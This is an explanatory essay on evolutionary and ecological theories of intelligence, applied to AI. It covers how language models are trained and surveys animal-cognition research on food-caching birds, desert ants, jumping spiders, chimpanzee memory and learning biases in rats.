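# Evolutionary and ecological accounts of intelligence, and what they suggest for AI

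## Intelligence as a solution to the problems a mind faces

Evolutionary and ecological accounts of intelligence explain a mind's strengths and weaknesses by the problems it had to solve as it was formed. An animal's way of life sets problems such as finding food in winter or keeping track of rivals, while a machine's problems come from its training. On this view, a bat, a crow, a person and a chatbot may all be intelligent but good at different things. Biologists and psychologists developed the idea for animals and people. More recently, some cognitive scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), partly to predict where AI systems will fail and partly to ask how closely they resemble people.

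### Selection, adaptation and niche

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help organisms to survive and reproduce become common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews the biologist Richard Lewontin's well-known statement of its conditions, which are that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring take after their parents. Charles Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more young, which inherit their long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population.

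An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Whether a trait helps depends on the species' niche, meaning where it lives, what it eats, what threatens it and what it competes with. For example, long legs help a hunter that runs down deer but would hinder a mole in a tunnel.

Darwin applied the same reasoning to minds in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the gap between people and apes was immense. An ape might crack nuts with a stone, he wrote, but it could not think of shaping the stone into a tool. But he argued that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in other animals, at least in an early form. If he was right, human intelligence has the same sort of origin as a wolf's legs, and biologists can study it in the same way.

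The older idea of a ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, goes back to Aristotle. It ranked humans above apes, apes above dogs, and so on down. Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree, with living species at the tips of the branches. A modern fish is not an earlier stage of a monkey, because both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. The ladder nonetheless survived in psychology. Marino (2024) quotes Harry Harlow, an influential psychologist, who in 1958 expected animals' abilities on learning tasks to "correspond roughly to their positions on the phylogenetic scale". Darwin's phrase about degree does not require a ladder, though it can suggest one. Species can differ in degree on separate abilities, so one may have better memory and another better attention.

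Even if cognitive evolution branches like a tree, some abilities may evolve in a fixed order. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) looks for abilities that always appear before others. He compares learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, with learning from the good or bad results of one's own actions. Based on a 2013 review of invertebrate learning, he finds that every animal known to do the second can also do the first, while some animals, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons, seem to do only the first. He is cautious about this pattern because a missing report is weak evidence of a missing ability, and some specialists doubt that experiments can separate the two kinds of learning at all. Even if the pattern holds, it orders only a few abilities, and it can't be used to rank a crow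 against a dolphin because both learn in both ways.

### A provisional definition

Here, intelligence means the capacity to use information to reach goals in environments. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew a similar definition from the psychological literature, describing intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Marta Halina quotes their definition as a starting point in *Kinds of Intelligence*.

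The provisional definition omits the "wide range" because including it would assume that competence in one environment and competence in others go together, which is one of the points in dispute. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, could not transfer its skill to chess, or even to Go under altered rules, so Halina counts it as a case of narrow rather than general intelligence. A creature could satisfy the shorter definition with a single all-purpose ability or with dozens of separate abilities, each good for one task.

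Evolutionary theory alone does not decide between these. A niche that poses the same problem year after year might favour a specialised solution, whereas Halina points out that unpredictable change favours flexibility that carries over to new situations. She concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term, useful for pointing researchers towards a broad class of phenomena but too general for detailed work. She suggests they study more specific capacities, such as learning and problem solving.

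The definition also does not specify which mechanisms must produce intelligent behaviour. Halina argues that behaviour can be intelligent even if it comes from inborn programmes or learned associations, contrary to a common view. In her account, both support flexible behaviour in complicated ways. Her point also applies to machines, since showing that a system learned statistical associations is not enough to show that it has no intelligence.

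### Explaining a system by its problem

The teleological approach, from the Greek *telos* for "goal", explains what a system does well and badly by the problem it was shaped to solve. It draws partly on the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished several levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, while other levels cover how it solves the problem and in what physical material. An abacus and a pocket calculator match at the computational level because both add, even though one uses beads and the other uses circuits.

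In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020) describes how Marr and the psychologists Roger Shepard and John Anderson converged on the strategy of stating the abstract problem behind some piece of human thinking, working out the ideal solution, and using that solution to make sense of what people do. Anderson argued in 1990 that specifying the problem requires identifying the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the computational limits it works under.

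McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, put the same three questions to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in a machine | In a basic language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task | Predicting the next word |
| Environment | Training data | Internet text, including computer code |
| Computational limits | Architecture | The Transformer, a type of neural network |

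The approach is most informative when someone uses a system for a purpose other than the one that shaped it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the human body. Lower back pain is one result of a changed task, since the mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs and people now walk on two. The human taste for fatty food made sense when such food was scarce, but it does harm in a changed environment where doughnuts are cheap. The blind spot in each eye comes from the architecture, since the retina has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it. The same reasoning can predict strengths, such as good spatial memory in birds that live on stored seeds.

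Such explanations can be wrong, because it is easy to invent a purpose after the fact. In 1979 Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould warned biologists against treating every trait as an adaptation, when some are by-products of other traits. McCoy and colleagues accept the warning. They do not expect goals to explain everything about language models, and they use the approach as a source of hypotheses to test. The approach is easier to apply to language models in one respect, because developers know what task they set and what data they used, even if they often keep the data secret, whereas nobody can observe the environments in which human ancestors evolved.

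### How a language model is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To make a language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A long word such as "unbelievable" might become three tokens. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

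Training then compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is

loss = −log P(next token | all the tokens before it).

The loss is about 1.39 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and this repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. To produce text, the finished model picks a token according to its predictions, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again, which is called autoregression.

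The network doesn't need separate training in arithmetic or French during this phase. It acquires such abilities to the extent that they help with prediction. For example, a network that can add can better predict what follows "17 + 25 =". McCoy and colleagues therefore prefer to think of a language model doing mathematics as a next-word predictor that someone is using to solve mathematics problems.

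Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. This phase is called instruction tuning. After it, the model usually answers a question, whereas before it might have continued with more questions of the same sort. Since 2024 leading developers have also built reasoning models. They train these models to write out intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct or the model's program runs.

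McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, which was by far the longest phase of training. They conjectured that it also did the most to shape a model's basic character. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but it covers less of a current reasoning model, whose later training rewards correct answers even when they aren't the most likely text. Anderson's question about the goal now has several answers for one system, so an analyst has to ask it for each phase of training.

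### The argument from problems to abilities

Griffiths (2020) supplies most of the argument that connects animals, people and machines. In numbered form it runs as follows.

1. Minds fit the problems that shaped them.
2. Different species face different problems, and their minds differ accordingly.
3. Limits on time, computation and communication mark the problems that human minds have to solve.
4. AI systems face problems with other limits.
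5. So the abilities and errors of AI systems will have a different shape from those of people.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, and premise 2 is in effect the evidence for it. If related species with different niches have the same mental strengths, there is little reason to expect the principle to hold for machines. Evidence that some animals are better than others at nearly everything would also weaken the principle, though perhaps not refute it, since a broad ability could itself be an adaptation to a varied or changeable niche.

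The limits in premise 3 are that a person can learn only from one lifetime's experience, thinks with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy that brain's contents into anyone else's. Griffiths notes that these limits make each other worse. Having little time makes limited brain capacity a greater handicap, and the lack of direct copying makes it hard to use anyone else's brain. From these limits he derives much of what people regard as typical of human intelligence, including quick learning, breaking problems into parts, and culture that builds up over generations.

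Griffiths admits that all vertebrates share these limits. Premise 3 can therefore help explain how people differ from machines, but not, on its own, how they differ from chimpanzees. To explain that difference, other researchers have proposed that people occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they live by outwitting the biological defences of their competitors, or a "cultural niche", in which they rely on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated.

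Premise 4 is true of most present systems because of how they are engineered. Developers can supply more data than anyone could take in over a lifetime, add processors, and copy what one system has learned directly into another. Not every machine need have these advantages. Griffiths describes human problems as a subset of the problems that machines might face, and gives the example of a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow radio link. He would expect such a machine to have more in common with a human mind. Language models have a training task and hardware unlike anything in human evolution, but people wrote most of the text they learn from, under human limits and for human purposes. The environment, one of Anderson's three factors, is therefore largely human for these models, which is a reason to expect some resemblance to human minds.

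The step to 5 also assumes that different problems call for different solutions. They often do, but a shepherd and a banker can use the same arithmetic. The conclusion is safest as a claim about the overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses that allows for considerable overlap. McCoy and colleagues are similarly careful about the errors they went on to test for. They predict that one kind of task will be harder for a language model than another, but do not claim that the model cannot do the harder one. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026) goes further in *Complementary Intelligence*, calling talk of a single-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" to the understanding of both humans and machines.

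### A stronger conclusion

Points 1 to 5 do not imply that AI will never surpass people at everything, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from the same line of thought. Suppose a person scores 60 on one test and 80 on another, while a machine scores 95 and 85. The person does better on the second test than on the first, and the machine does the reverse, but the machine outscores the person on both. Griffiths writes of "potentially superhuman machines" and claims only that one flavour of intelligence will remain uniquely human.

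The stronger conclusion needs another premise. One possibility is that being stronger at some tasks always makes a mind weaker at others. This is plausible for an animal, whose brain has to fit in a skull and run on the food it can find, but a developer can enlarge a machine or join two specialised ones together. Another possibility is that some human problems can never become training tasks, but that would need its own argument. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) raises a similar doubt for a different reason. It argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a machine does not surpass it just by outscoring individuals on tests. This objection compares the machine with something more like a society than a person, and it would be just as strong if niches had no influence on minds.

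## How animal minds are fitted to particular ways of life

Biologists have tested the premise that different problems produce different minds most thoroughly on birds that hide food and have to find it again.

An adaptive specialisation is a mental ability that selection has strengthened for one kind of problem in a species' niche. A circus bear's ability to ride a bicycle is not an adaptive specialisation, because cycling never helped bears to raise more cubs. A species that did better than its relatives at every task would need a different explanation, because its advantage would not be limited to one kind of problem.

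Nobody can go back and watch the selection, so researchers look for four kinds of evidence that it happened:

1. Animals whose niche demands the ability are better at it than close relatives whose niche does not, without being better at everything.
2. The part of the brain that supports the ability differs to match.
3. Offspring inherit some of the difference between good and poor performers.
4. Good performers live longer or leave more offspring.

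Lewontin's conditions for natural selection include that a trait is inherited and that it affects survival or reproduction. In *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) argue that biologists should test whether mental abilities meet these conditions, as they would for any other trait. They note that most studies of animal cognition use only a few individuals because training takes so long, so these studies reveal little about the variation that selection acts on.

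Biologists measure inheritance with a quantity called heritability. It is the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic effects which add up and pass from parent to offspring:

h² = V_A / V_P,

where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_A is the part due to those additive effects. If h² is 0, the young of good performers inherit no advantage on average, and selection has nothing to work on. A low value does not mean that genes are irrelevant. Genes build the human hand, but most differences in how many fingers people have come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Strong selection in the past can also use up genetic variation, which leaves a low value for an ability that selection did shape.

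### Nutcrackers and jays

Clark's nutcracker is a relative of the crow that lives high in the mountains of western North America. In autumn it pushes pine seeds into the soil, a few at a time, in thousands of places. It eats the stored seeds through the winter and feeds them to its young in spring. On the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona, it shares the pines with the pinyon jay and the western scrub jay. The pinyon jay depends on stored seeds nearly as much as the nutcracker does. The scrub jay lives lower down, where winters are milder, and depends much less on stored seeds. Balda and Kamil's *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* describes how closely the birds' bodies and habits correspond to how much each species depends on stored seeds.

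| Species | Seeds one bird may store in a good autumn | How it carries them | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's nutcracker | 22,000 to 33,000 | Pouch under the tongue, up to 95 seeds | Up to 22 km |
| Pinyon jay | Up to 26,000 | Expandable gullet, about 40 seeds | Up to 11 km |
| Western scrub jay | About 6,000 | Mouth and bill, 3 to 5 seeds | Usually 1 km at most |

Balda and Kamil predicted that spatial memory would follow the same order. In 1989 they let birds into a small room whose raised floor had 180 holes. The birds hid pine seeds in sand-filled cups set into the holes. In one condition they could choose among 90 cups, and in the other only 15. Seven days later each bird returned to look for its seeds, and Balda and Kamil measured its accuracy as the proportion of probed holes that contained seeds. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays were significantly more accurate than scrub jays in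 both conditions.

However, the pinyon jays had put their seeds in clumps, so a jay that remembered one spot could have found the rest by digging nearby. In a follow-up experiment, researchers spread out the available cups and then tested the jays on clusters of four holes, with a seed in one hole of each cluster. A bird that guesses digs in zero, one, two or three wrong holes equally often, which averages 1.5 errors. The pinyon jays averaged about 0.75. Nutcrackers might also have succeeded without memory, by storing and searching in the kinds of places they like. Balda and Kamil tested this by making them store food in places they did not prefer, and the birds still went back there, according to *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements*.

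A harder objection is that a species can do badly in a laboratory for reasons unrelated to memory, such as fear of the room or indifference to the reward. The psychologist Euan Macphail raised this objection to claims of species differences in general. The best reply is to repeat the comparison with tasks that have little in common. Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, tested six birds from each of the three species and six Mexican jays, which are close relatives of the scrub jay. Each bird emptied four holes, left the room for five minutes and returned to find eight holes open. Only the four new ones held food, so the bird had to remember where it had already been. All four species began with about the same accuracy, but the nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and ended up more accurate. Laboratory experience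 can't explain the nutcrackers' lead, because the nutcrackers had no such experience, while three of the six scrub jays had been in earlier experiments.

Another test used coloured spots on a screen. A bird saw a red or green spot, waited, and then had to peck the colour it had not just seen. Nutcrackers had no advantage. The pinyon and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, did best, although the differences between species were not statistically significant. When the same birds did the task with locations instead of colours, the nutcrackers were far ahead of all three jays. This pair of results is the most informative in the series, because if nutcrackers were simply cleverer, or calmer in captivity, they should have led on colour as well. Nutcrackers do not see space more precisely either. Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, found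 that the two jay species they tested were better than nutcrackers at judging the distance between two landmarks.

Some results do not fit the hypothesis. If the species differ in how long they remember, the gap between them should grow with the delay. Bednekoff, Balda and colleagues (1997), in *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species*, did find better memory in nutcrackers and pinyon jays than in the other two jays after delays of 10 to 250 days. However, when Kamil and colleagues varied the delay unpredictably in their maze, the species differed after five minutes and after an hour, but not after three or five hours. They suggest that a bird has to notice, encode, retain and retrieve a location, and that tasks differ in which of these steps they make difficult. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the original hypothesis harder to refute. Gould-Beierle (2000),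 in *A comparison of four corvid species*, also found that scrub jays and pinyon jays both did better than nutcrackers in another radial maze. Most of the tests favour the predicted order, but four species are too few to settle the matter.

### A larger hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain region that supports memory for places in birds and mammals. Krebs, Sherry and colleagues (1989), in *Hippocampal specialization of food-storing birds*, measured it in 52 birds from 35 species or subspecies. It was significantly larger, relative to the rest of the brain and to body size, in species that store food. None of the other life-history traits they examined was associated with its size. *Inferring Spatial Memory*, from the textbook publisher Macmillan, describes the difference as about twofold.

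Black-capped chickadees, small North American songbirds that hide thousands of seeds in scattered places, need the hippocampus to find them again. In experiments described in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* (Sherry, 1999), chickadees with surgical damage to the hippocampus hid as many seeds as before and searched for them as often, but their searches were no more accurate than chance.

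To find out what the birds had lost, Sherry and a colleague trained chickadees on one of two tasks in a room with 72 small holes. For one group, food was always in the same six holes. For the other, it moved on every trial, and a card of a particular colour marked each hole that held food. Damage to the hippocampus made the first group much worse at its task and left the second group unaffected. The colour task had taken the birds about twice as many trials to learn, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Shiflett et al. (2003) point out that such experiments can't show whether the bird has failed to form the memory, keep it or recall it.

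These operations show what the hippocampus is for, but they are limited evidence of specialisation, because dark-eyed juncos and pigeons, which do not store food, lose the same ability after the same damage. The specialisation must therefore lie in how much of the ability a species has, and the size of the hippocampus is an imperfect guide to that. Pinyon jays have a smaller hippocampus than nutcrackers, yet Kamil and colleagues found that the two performed about equally in most tests. The hippocampus also grows as a bird gains experience of storing food, so a difference in size between two adults may partly reflect how much food each has stored.

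### Why comparing species was not enough

If storing food selects for spatial memory, that memory should differ most between birds that store food and birds that do not. Experimenters looked for this difference for years, mostly in tits and chickadees. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* suggests that these birds may not remember a hiding place the way a nutcracker does. A tit moving through its winter territory may only need to recognise a good spot when it reaches one, whereas a bird that flies many kilometres to its food has to recall where to go.

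Comparisons of food-storing and non-storing birds have given mixed results. Healy (2022), who took part in much of this work, reports in *Adding the neuro to cognition* that storers often tended to do better in tests of spatial memory, but that the difference was often not statistically significant. For a while storers also seemed to rely on a feeder's position, while non-storers went by its colour. Then great tits, which do not store food, turned out to prefer position too once they had visited a feeder several times, and mountain chickadees, which do store food, went by colour in one learning task.

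Experiments eventually found a clearer difference in how long the birds remember. Storing tits remembered even a single location for longer than non-storing tits, but they could not remember more locations at once. Their larger hippocampus therefore came with an improvement in one component of spatial memory. This partly makes sense because a storing bird's food may lie hidden for weeks, but a bird with thousands of hiding places might be expected to need more capacity too. Healy adds that the delays in the laboratory were much shorter than those in the wild.

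Comparisons between species are hard to interpret because two species differ in diet, eyesight, boldness and much else, and any of these could affect a score. In many of these experiments, the non-storers were not close relatives of the storers. Testing more birds of the same two species measures the difference in scores more precisely but does not identify its cause. The comparison also can't show whether a better memory helps a bird survive, since that requires following individuals with better and worse memories through the same winters.

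Researchers made more progress by comparing chickadee populations within a species. Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton kept black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado in the same laboratory conditions. Alaskan winters are longer and colder, so forgetting where food is stored is more dangerous there. The Alaskan birds stored more food, recovered a larger share of it and had a larger hippocampus. They also did better on a spatial memory task, but not on a nonspatial version of it. Researchers later found a similar pattern along a gradient from Alaska to Kansas, including in birds raised in captivity, so practice in the wild probably doesn't explain all of it. Mountain chickadees from high elevations differed from those at low elevations in the same way.

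These birds have the same senses, kind of body and habit of storing food, which rules out most rival explanations. Healy sums up the result as a bigger hippocampus and better spatial memory, rather than a big brain or a smarter bird.

### Memory and survival in mountain chickadees

In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024), Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues followed 227 wild mountain chickadees to see whether those with better memories lived longer. Each bird wore a leg band with an electronic tag. The researchers hung up square frames that each held eight feeders with motorised doors that read the tags, and assigned every bird one feeder that would open for it. A trial began when the bird landed on any feeder and ended when it reached its own, and its score was the average number of wrong feeders it tried per trial. A bird that chose at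 random would average 3.5, and all of the birds learned to do better than that.

Every trial ended with one seed, however many mistakes the bird had made, and poor learners completed as many trials as good ones. This means the experiment did not lengthen the good learners' lives by feeding them better. After four days, the researchers assigned each bird a new feeder. Learning to abandon the old feeder, called reversal learning, is a common measure of mental flexibility and has no known role in finding stored food.

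The birds lived 2.1 years on average, and the oldest reached 8. Birds that made fewer errors in the first 20 trials tended to live longer. Each extra wrong feeder per trial was associated with an expected life span about a third shorter (a coefficient of −0.41 on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66). The model predicts 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. Mountain chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so two more years could mean 14 more young. The link remained among the 178 birds that survived their first winter. Reversal learning, which 207 birds completed, had no significant link with life span.

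The figures of 3.1 and 1.2 years are predictions for the two extremes, and most birds fall between them. The study is also observational, so something other than memory might explain the longer lives. For example, a chick from a well-fed brood might grow up both to learn faster and to live longer. The reversal result counts against this explanation, because good health should have helped there too. Together with the evidence from the Alaskan birds, the study is strong evidence that selection favours this particular kind of memory in birds that live on stored food.

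In *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds*, Applegate, Aronov and Goldberg (2022) tracked captive black-capped chickadees in an arena with 64 covered hiding places. The birds remembered which places held seeds and which they had already checked. But each bird also had lasting favourite areas and tended to search near the last place it had visited. Success at finding food in the wild therefore depends on habit as well as memory, which is one reason to test memory by assigning each bird an arbitrary feeder.

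### Do birds inherit a better memory?

There is evidence that differences in spatial memory are inherited in mountain chickadees. A study of 42 wild birds found about ten places in the genome that together accounted for 87% of the variation. That percentage is probably too high, because small genetic studies like this one tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

The North Island robin of New Zealand, or toutouwai, stores worms and insects for a few hours or days. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, gave 40 wild robins a row of eight wells with leather lids, one of which always held a mealworm. Over 30 trials, the robins flipped between 72 and 133 lids each, where a perfect score was 30 and the worst possible was 240. The researchers then compared relatives' scores, using a family tree from a decade of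 monitoring, and estimated heritability at 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.139.

This is a problem for the theory, because earlier work on the same population had linked memory to the number of offspring that males raised. Vámos and Shaw (2025), in *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice*, also found that robins with better memories carried food further before hiding it, which may protect it from thieves. Memory seems to matter to these birds even though they may inherit little of the variation in it. Vámos and colleagues suggest that birds that suffer more theft may spread their food more widely and improve their memory through practice, rather than spreading it widely because their memory is better. They compare this with London taxi drivers, in whom part of the hippocampus grew as they learned the city's streets.

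The sample was small, though, and 31 of the 71 birds in the wider study had unknown parents. The method can also miss a genetic effect. In a study of self-control in almost 400 great tits, the estimate from family trees could not exclude zero, but variants found by searching the genome explained 21% of the differences. Selection on memory may also be weak in Wellington, where winters are mild and insects are available all year, so a robin that forgets a worm can usually find another. If so, the contrast with mountain chickadees is roughly what the theory would predict, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested separately.

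### How desert ants find home

A niche can explain why an animal needs an ability without explaining how the ability works. Birds that store food find their way back to it by remembering places. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on salt flats in North Africa, has few landmarks to remember, and the ground is too hot for scent trails to last. A forager wanders alone for a hundred metres or more in search of dead insects. When it finds one, it runs almost straight back to a nest hole it can't see.

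It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. The ant gets its direction from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and its distance from its steps. If it walks a distance dᵢ in direction θᵢ on each stretch of its journey, the way home is

home = −Σ dᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ).

Suppose it walks 10 metres east, then 6 metres north, then 2 metres west:

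| Stretch | Metres east | Metres north |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m east | 10 | 0 |
| 6 m north | 0 | 6 |
| 2 m west | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |
| Way home | −8 | −6 |

The ant has walked 18 metres, but the straight distance home is √(8² + 6²) = 10 metres, roughly to the south-west. It needs to remember only the latest total, not the route. As the ant runs back, the total shrinks towards zero, and when the total reaches zero, the ant searches for the nest in loops. If someone picks it up at the food and puts it down 20 metres away, it runs the same distance in the same direction and searches in the wrong place.

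Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs to stumps, then put the ants in a parallel channel to run home. Ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, those on stilts after about 15.3, and those on stumps after about 5.8. This is as expected if the ants repeated the number of steps they took on the way out, because a step on stilts covers more ground. When the altered ants later made the whole trip on their new legs, they searched at about the right distance again, so the operation had not just confused them.

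In 1988 Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner made ants take a route with one sharp turn and found that the ants headed home at a slightly wrong angle, always to the same side. They proposed that ants use a simple rule to approximate the sum of their movements, rather than calculating it exactly. The rule works well on ordinary foraging trips because left and right turns roughly balance, so the errors largely cancel out.

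Many other animals, including bees, rats and people, can integrate a path to some extent, so desert ants did not evolve the ability from nothing. They are unusual in how far and how accurately they do it. Foraging ants are workers that rarely breed, so selection presumably acts through the success of whole colonies, which makes the ability's effect on offspring harder to measure than in a chickadee.

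### How Portia plans a route

Path integration gives an ant the direction of its nest but no information about a wall in between. *Portia*, a group of jumping spiders up to about a centimetre long, hunts other spiders, which may eat it if it approaches from the wrong side. Unlike the ant, it can often see its target but has no direct way to get there, and a detour may take the target out of view.

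Two of a jumping spider's eight eyes see fine detail, but only in a small patch at a time. The spider moves the retinas behind their fixed lenses to build a picture piece by piece. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and colleagues in the 1990s, a spider on a raised platform could see prey and two possible routes to it, one of which had a gap. The spider scanned both routes before leaving. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggested that its gaze follows a continuous surface away from the prey and turns back on reaching a gap, so that its attention gradually settles on the unbroken route. The spider then climbed down and headed for that route, even if it first had to move away from the prey.

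In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested whether 15 species of spider, *Portia* and its relatives, could plan a route to prey. From the top of a tower, the spider could see two boxes, one with prey in it. Water, which these spiders avoid, surrounded the base, so the spider had to climb down and take one of two walkways. Once down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than not.

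A spider that sets off correctly after losing sight of its prey must remember something of what it saw. It may remember something like a map of the route, or only the position where its gaze came to rest. The scanning rule would produce good detours in either case. It would also explain why the spider takes so long, since a very small brain can make up for limited capacity by taking more time to examine a scene piece by piece. Such slow scanning would be useless to a hawk, but it suits a spider whose prey sits in a web.

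### Ayumu's memory for numbers

The chimpanzee Ayumu is a reason for caution about concluding, from examples like the birds, ants and spiders, that any animal with a striking skill has an adaptive specialisation for it. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught chimpanzees at Kyoto University, including Ayumu, to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared in random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in the right order from memory.

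When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short to look from one numeral to the next, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed close to 80%. The researchers concluded that young chimpanzees can have a better memory of this kind than adult humans. Matsuzawa later suggested this was because human ancestors lost some of this immediate memory as they gained language.

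Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice at the 210-millisecond task, and they matched Ayumu's accuracy. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found that trained people did at least as well as Ayumu. His performance is still remarkable, and a chimpanzee may well learn the task differently from a person. But the original comparison did not separate the effects of species and training, and the story about language was meant to explain a difference that practice could remove. A better test would give both species equal practice and then try a similar task on which the supposed specialist should have no advantage, like the colour task used with the nutcrackers.

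## Whether animals also differ in general intelligence

A nutcracker's strong memory for places suits its niche, but the rest of its mind could still depend on abilities it shares with other animals. General intelligence is ability that shows across many different kinds of tasks. If most of what animals can do depended on it, niches would explain only a few extra skills, and the premise that minds fit the problems that shaped them would be much less useful.

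### Thorndike's laws of learning

Early experimental psychologists looked for laws of learning that would hold for every species. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, described a caged monkey that had to open a box with a piece of banana inside. A nail and a wire held the door shut. The monkey pulled at the bars, tipped the box and played with the nail, and after 36 minutes it happened to pull the nail out and open the door. The second time took 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and after more trials the monkey went straight to the nail. Thorndike found the same type of learning in fish, birds, cats and dogs.

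Thorndike explained learning with two laws. The law of effect is that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction followed it there before, and less likely if discomfort did. The law of exercise is that repetition also strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Thorndike argued that these two laws account for all learning, including imitation and human reasoning. But he thought species differ in how many links they form, how quickly and how finely. He ranked fish low on this scale, monkeys higher and people at the top.

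### Why rats blame the taste when they fall ill

Many later psychologists assumed that they could discover universal principles of learning by studying any convenient case, such as a rat pressing a lever. Taken strictly, this assumption implies that an animal can link any signal it notices with any consequence about equally easily. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) found that this is not true of rats. In the experiment, rats licked a spout that gave sweetened water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others electric shocks to their feet. They later tested the rats with the taste alone and with the light and noise alone.

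| | Reaction to the sweet taste | Reaction to the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| After illness | Strong avoidance | Much weaker avoidance |
| After shock | Much weaker avoidance | Strong avoidance |

These results can't be explained by the taste alone being easier to notice, because the shocked rats did not avoid it. Nor can they be explained by illness alone being a harsher punishment, because the rats that fell ill did not avoid the light and noise.

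However, Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them nervous of lights and noises, even if they haven't linked the signal with what followed it. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon fade. In 1981 they gave each rat a single pairing of a signal with either shock or illness. The next day they gave it the other, so all the rats had experienced both before the test. The rats still showed the original pattern. Domjan and another colleague found a similar pattern in day-old rats, which learned to avoid a taste after illness and a surface texture after shock. The bias therefore doesn't depend on long experience of food and its effects.

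These results refute the idea that all signals and consequences are equally easy to link. They do not show whether rats have separate mechanisms for learning about food and about danger. One mechanism could form both kinds of link if some connections are easier to strengthen from the start. Thorndike himself acknowledged that some responses connect with a situation more readily than others.

The original experiment also compared rats only with other rats. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and bobwhite quail water that was both blue and sour, and then made them ill. Afterwards the rats avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail, which find their food by sight, avoided blue water even more strongly than sour water. In 2003 John Ratcliffe and colleagues reported that vampire bats did not learn to avoid a taste that came before illness, although three other species of bat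 did. Vampire bats live entirely on fresh blood, so they have little need to learn which tastes to avoid. In both studies the differences between species fit their diets, though all the species may still learn by forming associations.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail (1987) proposed in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. He called this the null hypothesis, the statistical term for an assumption of no difference that researchers keep until the evidence overturns it. He excluded humans because, in his view, they have an inborn capacity for language that helps them with almost every other problem.

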